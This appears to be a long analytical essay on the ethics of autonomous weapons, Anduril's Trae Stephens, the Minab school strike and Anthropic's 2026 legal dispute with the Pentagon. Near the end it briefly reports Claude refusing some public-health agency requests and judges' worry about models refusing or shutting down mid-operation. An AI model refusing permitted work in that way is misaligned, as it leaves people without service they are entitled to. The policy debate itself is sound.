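A loitering munition can hunt tanks with a human in the loop, meaning that the operator watches its video, sees a tank, and approves the strike. Or the operator can mark out an area on a map, tell the drone to look for tanks there for the next 40 minutes, and launch it, leaving the software to pick the target. Nobody approves the attack in the second case, but the commander who chose the area, the time limit and the type of target is accountable for it. The directive allows both, provided the second drone passes the senior review.

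How well the second drone discriminates depends heavily on where the commander sends it. Suppose its software recognises 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks:

- In an area with 20 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, it will pick out 19 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles. About one attack in six will hit civilians.
- If 18 of the tanks have driven away, it will pick out about 2 tanks and the same 4 civilian vehicles. Two attacks in three will hit civilians.

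The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a manufacturer's accuracy figure isn't enough to determine whether an attack is just. An operator with a clear picture and enough time to check each target would catch some of the errors.

The critics' best argument about discrimination is that combatants are harder to recognise than tanks. A person with a rifle may be a combatant or a farmer. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering becomes someone it is wrong to attack, often within seconds, and recognising that requires understanding what people are doing as well as what they look like.

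The best reply is that even the faulty drone may kill fewer civilians if the commander would otherwise shell the area with unguided artillery. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the Blog of the APA, argues that those who want a ban must show that their objections outweigh strong moral reasons to keep developing the technology. The post defends developing such weapons but not using them, which seems about right for weapons that target people. The drone also has to be compared with the best weapon the commander could have used. A munition whose operator checks the target is better than artillery too, and where the radio link works it is usually a better choice than the drone.

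Fury raises a different problem, which is how little time the pilot may have to judge each attack. Suppose a pilot commands six of the jets, and each finds two possible targets in the same minute. If the pilot has to approve every attack, they have five seconds for each decision. With the 20 aircraft that Stephens imagines, they would have a second and a half, while also flying a plane, and their approval would be a formality. The more machines each person manages, the less judgment they can put into each attack. The alternatives to approving every attack are to let the jets attack unless the pilot objects, or to give them a mission and let them carry it out.

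Air combat may still be one of the better places for autonomy, because there are few civilians in the sky and airliners broadcast their identity. People also make mistakes there. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They believed it was a fighter descending towards them, though the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing.

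### Did war become less lethal after 1945?

Stephens told Sourcery that weapons grew ever more lethal until the atomic bomb in 1945, when humanity decided "I don't think we want to do this". Since then, he says, humanity has been climbing "back down the ladder" by making weapons more accurate.

The date is wrong. The United States had only a handful of atomic bombs at the end of 1945. Bombs later became far more powerful, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested one more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000, largely because of arms-control treaties and the end of the Cold War.

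The claim about accuracy has some support, however. The total explosive power of the American arsenal peaked around 1960, long before the Cold War ended, partly because more accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with smaller warheads.

Conventional weapons fit his story less well. The wars in Korea and Vietnam each killed well over a million people, and American aircraft dropped mostly unguided bombs in both. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of what American aircraft dropped in the 1991 Gulf War and about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. War has killed a smaller share of humanity since 1945 than it did in the 1940s, but guided weapons came into wide use much too late to have started that decline.

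Precision doesn't always protect civilians either, because some people who could use it to spare them don't want to. United Nations monitors in Ukraine found that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians there in January 2025 than any other weapon. The pilots of these drones can see exactly whom they are about to hit.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a girls' school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The missiles were precise, but people, not an autonomous weapon, had chosen the wrong target.

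Better aim doesn't fix mistakes in choosing targets, because a more accurate weapon also hits the wrong targets more reliably. If planners choose correctly nine times in ten, a weapon that hits what it aims at half the time will hit a wrongly chosen target in 5 percent of strikes. A weapon that hits 99 percent of the time will do so in almost 10 percent. The accurate weapon is still better overall, since it hits far more of the right targets and endangers fewer bystanders by missing.

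AI's role is disputed. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, built largely by Palantir, Stephens's former employer. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme begun in 2017. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* explains that it identifies targets quickly, which shortens the time between detecting a target and destroying it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline presents one contributing cause as the whole explanation, as does the headline of a French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Palantir says there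 is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

The Pentagon could help to settle this by publishing what it knows. It opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to release its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It had still not released them by 26 November, Newsweek reported that month in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

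The Minab school strike casts doubt on the idea that a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer called it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. If software proposes targets faster than people can check them, people may approve whatever it proposes. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many teams shared that work, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, but it suggests that checking every target afresh would be hard.

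Stephens could reasonably reply that a loitering munition can send live video of its target before it strikes, and that an operator watching the school might have seen children and called off the attack. That would be a real improvement over a missile relying on old images. But the operator would need the time and authority to refuse, and the argument supports keeping a person in the loop.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

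Stephens's question to Swisher about whom to blame when a machine errs is an old one in philosophy. In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow argued that it may have no good answer. The programmers can't foresee everything the weapon will do, the commander doesn't control its choices, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be blamed for a death it causes.

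*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that much of the anxiety about military AI is misplaced, because artillery, strategic bombing and guided missiles had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. That answers the complaint about distance, but not Sparrow's objection. A gunner knows roughly where a shell will land, whereas a commander who launches a drone to hunt for tanks knows the area and the type of target, but may have no idea which vehicle the software will confuse with a tank.

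The Pentagon can close much of this gap by naming one officer to answer for each launch. If that officer sends a tank-hunting drone over a road full of refugees, the blame is clear. It is less clear if the drone passed every test and then failed in a way no one expected. The officer could still lose a command, as captains sometimes do when their ships run aground, but that penalty is meant to encourage care and doesn't show that the officer did wrong.

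Stephens raised the possibility of blaming the manufacturer but did not settle it. American courts generally protect a military supplier from lawsuits over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications for it. Anduril designs its products before selling them, so it might find that protection harder to claim. Foreign victims of war would still face other obstacles in an American court.

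People also have to be held accountable after an attack. Nine months after Minab, the public still had no official account of who made which mistake, even though people had chosen the target.

### The Christian case, for and against

Stephens speaks publicly about his Christian faith. His wife, Michelle Stephens, helps run ACTS 17 Collective, a San Francisco group that hosts talks on faith and technology, and he has spoken there on leadership, calling and AI, according to Religion News Service's *Silicon Valley’s Christ-curious moment*. The line that "Jesus would approve" of his career comes from WIRED's headline for Levy's interview, not from Stephens himself.

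Stephens believes that work can serve God's plan. But a sense of calling can't show that a particular job is good, since people have felt called to do terrible things. He needs a separate reason to think that making weapons is right, and just war theory supplies it.

Stephens also needs an answer to Christian pacifism. He told Sourcery that pacifism is "only possible inside of a governing system with a monopoly on violence," meaning that pacifists can live safely because police and soldiers protect them. That is often true, and there is no such protector between countries. But pacifism is possible without that protection. Many early Christians refused to fight while the Roman state was killing them, and they knew they might be killed too. A theologian interviewed by Catholic Review calls pacifism the default position for Christians and says that even just war theorists have peace as their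 goal. Stephens has a reasonable argument that somebody must be ready to use force, but it doesn't establish which weapons they should have.

The Catholic Church has become Stephens's most prominent religious opponent on that question, though it was not responding to him. The Holy See called in 2024 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that he wrote that nobody may leave the decision to kill to "opaque or automated processes". He reasoned that moral judgment involves conscience and "the recognition of the other as a person", as quoted in PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*. A machine has no conscience and does not recognise anyone as a person, so on this view it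 wrongs the people it kills even when it picks the right targets, and better software would not change that.

The pope went further and called just war theory itself "outdated", because people have so often used it to justify any war they liked. USCCB's *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (2026) records that he still accepted a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, replied that the abuse of a doctrine does not refute it. That reply is fair and useful for Stephens, but the same article says that new weapons give more weight to the theory's condition that a war must not cause worse evils than it removes.

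Other Christians have doubts about the technology or the business. *When AI Goes to War* (2023), a column in the evangelical magazine Christianity Today, argues that "Judeo-Christian norms" are not enough to make AI warfare ethical. A writer for Catholic Moral Theology asks whether Catholics may work in the American arms industry at all. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* reports that a working group of investors, who together manage more than $18 trillion, is discussing whether to sell their stakes in some defence technology companies.

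The usual reply to the argument from dignity is that war has never offered much dignity. Landmines and shells fired from 20 miles away also kill without anyone recognising the victim as a person. If an autonomous weapon would kill one person where artillery would kill three, it is hard to argue that dignity requires the artillery. That reply is strong when the choice of weapon really does affect how many people die. But most countries have banned landmines that target people, which suggests that landmines are a poor model to follow.

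The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a similar limit in 2021. It wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to put strict limits on the rest. Stephens could accept that without giving up Fury or a munition that seeks out tanks, though attacking a tank also endangers the people inside.

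## Do technologists owe the military their help, and who sets the limits?

Even if some autonomous weapons are just, an engineer may not want to build them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to their company's part in Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. They wanted Google to leave the project and, according to Arena, to adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology". Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to use its AI in weapons, but dropped that pledge in 2025.

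Stephens and Luckey published an op-ed in The Washington Post that August. When Luckey announced it, he wrote that Silicon Valley needed to get smart on national security, and that this would often "mean picking sides".

### Good quests and bad ones

In 2022 Stephens and Markie Wagner, founder of the research firm Delphi Labs, wrote *Choose Good Quests*, an essay about what talented people in technology should do with their lives. It sorts projects, or "quests", in two ways. A good quest makes the future better than the present, and a bad one improves little or makes things worse. A hard quest is risky, complicated and likely to fail, while an easy one follows a known recipe. Curing cancer is good and hard, while launching another luxury credit card is bad and fairly easy. Stephens and Wagner think a few good quests are easy, but most of the good ones left are hard.

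Stephens and Wagner's moral claim depends on how few people can manage hard projects. Suppose a cure would be worth $100 billion to the public. A founder with money, contacts and a record of success has a 10 percent chance of producing it, and the next person willing to try has a 2 percent chance. If the founder retires instead, the chance of a cure falls by 8 percentage points, and the public loses $8 billion on average. Stephens and Wagner therefore call it "actually unethical" for the very best people to drop out or chase nonsense. They don't blame someone without knowledge of physics, money or contacts for staying out of nuclear fusion.

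This calculation only works if the project is good. If it caused a $100 billion loss instead, the gifted founder would do more damage than anyone else, and the public would be better off if the founder chose the yacht. Stephens and Wagner don't explain how to tell good projects from harmful ones. They list Anduril, Stephens's own company, as a good quest without arguing for it. They also list artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, but don't mention that some of the people working on it feared a disaster. The Google protesters also thought they were making the future better, and the essay doesn't show that they were wrong.

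Others object that the essay leaves out some kinds of work. In a reply, *Good Quests Nobody Chooses*, rebeccamark, a former congressional aide, argues that it favours projects that are technically hard but easy to fund. A battery company can seek government grants and military buyers, but a company that wants to look after old people has no such customer. Defence fits that description today, but in 2017 few investors would fund it. The reply also cites Forward, a chain of clinics that raised $657 million, some of it from Stephens's firm, Founders Fund, and closed in 2024. So the firm did back one of the neglected quests, and Forward's failure suggests that health care needs more than brave founders.

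A May 2026 essay in Fortune complains that the fashionable word "builders" flatters people who run for-profit start-ups and implicitly downgrades everyone else. Stephens has reason to take this seriously. He told Arena that the supply of talented people entering national-security work had "dried up" after the Cold War, and he thinks the Pentagon lacks officials who know how to buy well. By his own standards, a brilliant person who joined a Pentagon purchasing office would be on a very good quest, but "Choose Good Quests" includes no government job in its list of problems that need such people.

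### From watchtowers to warheads

Anduril said in 2018 that it would not build lethal weapons, according to Levy. It now makes cruise missiles and exploding drones. Stephens told Levy that the company changed in response to what it saw in the American military and around the world. He added that somebody would build such weapons anyway, and Anduril believed it could build them best. The dates fit the first part of his explanation, since Anduril announced armed versions of its Altius drone in October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

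The argument that "somebody would build them anyway" fits badly with *Choose Good Quests*. If it is true, an engineer does little harm by either building the weapons or refusing to, so the moral duty to help mostly disappears. Stephens needs the stronger claim that the weapons would be noticeably worse, or arrive later, without Anduril.

He also told Levy that he saw little use in a company setting its own ethical limits when a democratically elected government was already setting them. This is a good argument, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who sits on Anduril's board. Few people would want the head of a missile company to decide which wars its missiles are used in.

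But Anduril can't avoid setting limits itself. It chooses what to build before the Pentagon asks for anything, so it makes a moral decision about each weapon before the government does. The 2018 promise was a limit the company set for itself, stricter than the law, and it chose to drop it. Not all its partners are democracies, either. In 2025 Anduril announced a joint venture with EDGE, a weapons company owned by the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy. American officials have to approve arms exports, but their approval only makes a sale legal, and Anduril still has to decide whether the sale is right.

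In the same interview with Levy, Stephens accepted that somebody may one day tell an autonomous system to do something grossly unethical, but he trusted the existing processes for dealing with violations in war. Those processes start after the harm, so if the government sets the wrong limits, a company that wants to prevent the harm can argue in private, leave a feature out, or decline the contract. A soldier must disobey a plainly illegal order, and it would be strange if a company, which has sworn no oath, had less freedom to refuse.

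An order that is legal but wrong is a harder case. Saying that the government sets the limits doesn't help, because the company thinks the government has set them in the wrong place. The company may be mistaken, but its refusal does the country little harm if other suppliers are willing to do the work. Stephens's worry is much more serious when no other company can do it, because the company then has something close to a veto over an elected government.

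### Anthropic's refusals

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, faced these questions in 2026. It had no general objection to military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

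Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered several times to help it switch to another supplier.

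Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic on 24 February and called its concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* traces the quarrel to a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system that would put American weapons in space. Golden Dome is probably the best example for the Pentagon's side, because an interceptor may have only seconds to act, and a supplier's blanket ban on autonomous use could rule out its software for a purpose that endangers few civilians.

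Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the armed forces to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic refused, and Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military.

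Jack Shanahan, the general who ran Project Maven during the Google protest, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), though he might have been expected to back the Pentagon. He said he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he'd had for Google. The cases differ because the Google protesters wanted no part in the business of war, while Anthropic wanted to keep its contract with two exceptions.

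Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is easier to defend against Stephens's view than its limit on surveillance. The weapons limit is largely a manufacturer's warning, like an aircraft company telling the navy that its plane was not built to land on a carrier. Such a warning doesn't dictate strategy, and the reason for it would go away if the model became reliable enough. In refusing to help with lawful surveillance, Anthropic made a political judgment that the law is out of date, and Stephens thinks elected governments should make that kind of judgment. But the gap in the law that Anthropic describes is a problem for his view, because legislators are slow and "all lawful uses" covers whatever they have not yet forbidden.

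### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws against it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

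On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Katsas had worried that such a model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box".

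Katsas's worry has some merit. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, so the company can't switch it off during a battle. However, a model can refuse a request without any action by the company. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. But the Pentagon used a different version, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Unpredictability is a reason for caution about all such models, including those whose makers accepted the Pentagon's terms.

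For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of purchases covered by the surviving designation, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and it was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

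Employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in that court. Retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services filed another, so it is hard to describe the dispute as Silicon Valley against the military.

### Where Stephens and Luckey stand

Luckey supported the blacklisting. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would have gone further and that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

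In *Silicon Valley and Washington Must Build Together*, Stephens (2026) calls on Congress and the technology industry "to govern and build together". His editors introduced the dispute as a flash point in a "cold war" between the two, but he told Arena a few months later that he saw only "misunderstandings on both sides". He thinks the government is wrong to believe it doesn't really need technologists, and technologists are wrong to believe they can act with relative impunity. He gave the example of Microsoft, which "got smacked pretty hard by the government" some 20 years ago for forcing its web browser on customers.

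The Microsoft example supports Anthropic more than he may have meant. The government had to prove its case against Microsoft in court before a judge could order any penalty, but it punished Anthropic before proving a case. Amodei and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, also exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. They seem to have understood each other well and disagreed, so "misunderstandings" isn't quite the right word.

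If elected governments set the limits, the Pentagon was entitled to end the contract, but that doesn't mean it was entitled to make other companies shun Anthropic. Stephens has a selfish reason to care about this, because Anduril also wants to sell products on its own terms, and a future administration could treat Anduril the same way.

### The other end of the bargain

Stephens's influence over the government makes it harder to accept that he simply defers to it. In late 2016 he joined the team preparing the Defense Department for Trump's first term. According to Arena, the phone call from Luckey that led to Anduril also came late that year. The company began lobbying Washington early. In 2018 it hired Christian Brose, who had run the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

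Stephens gave advice again around the 2024 election, and press reports that November named him as a candidate for a senior Pentagon job. He didn't get one, but in 2025 Michael Obadal, an Anduril executive, became under secretary of the Army. Stephens told Arena that relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies were improving, and he credited a policy document from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and Thiel's former chief of staff.

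Stephens has thus helped to advise the government to which he says companies should defer. None of this proves wrongdoing, and a government that is bad at buying software needs advice from people who understand it. His known efforts concern how the Pentagon buys weapons more than the rules for using them, but if the Pentagon buys more autonomous weapons, it will also have more reason to keep those rules loose.

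Levy asked Stephens about Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 farewell address, in which the president warned against "unwarranted influence" by the military-industrial complex. Stephens said he reads the speech at least once a year. He took it to be about companies like Lockheed and Boeing, whose senior people move in and out of government until the companies and the government have the same interests. He said Anduril avoids some of that by keeping costs low and taking much of the risk itself.

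Stephens is right that a company spending its own money has less reason to drag out a project. But the careers of Brose and Obadal are examples of the movement he describes. Eisenhower also warned, less famously, in the same speech that public policy could become captive to a "scientific-technological elite". That warning applies at least as well to venture capitalists with engineering talent and friends in the White House as it does to Boeing.

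Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks venture capital adds another danger. In her *Finance and Society* article "From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling", she argues that the industry's need for fast growth and huge returns encourages hype and haste, which then change what armed forces regard as normal. Stephens's account of his business supports part of this. A large fund like his needs one enormous success, and a weapons company can only grow that big if governments buy a lot of weapons.

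The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, worries more about lobbying. Michael Brenes and William Hartung argued in a 2024 paper for the institute that investors and their allies were pushing new weapons into service too quickly. The Hill and Valley Forum is a yearly meeting of investors and politicians. Writing about the 2025 forum in the institute's magazine, Cleveland-Stout concluded that Silicon Valley had decided to lobby like Lockheed. Stephens spoke at the forum in March 2026. *Welcome to the war party* (Dwoskin, 2026) describes the forum as a small anti-China supper club that grew into a gathering of venture capitalists "eager for a piece" of the government's war business.

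The Quincy Institute would probably object to a large weapons budget whoever received it, and the primes have lobbied for decades. A start-up that wants to compete with them has to lobby too, or it will lose to companies with worse products and better connections. Stephens could answer much of the criticism by supporting longer waiting periods between jobs at the Pentagon and at defence companies, and full disclosure of investments by anyone who advises a presidential transition. Both rules would also hurt the primes, and Anduril could still compete under them if its weapons are as good as he believes.
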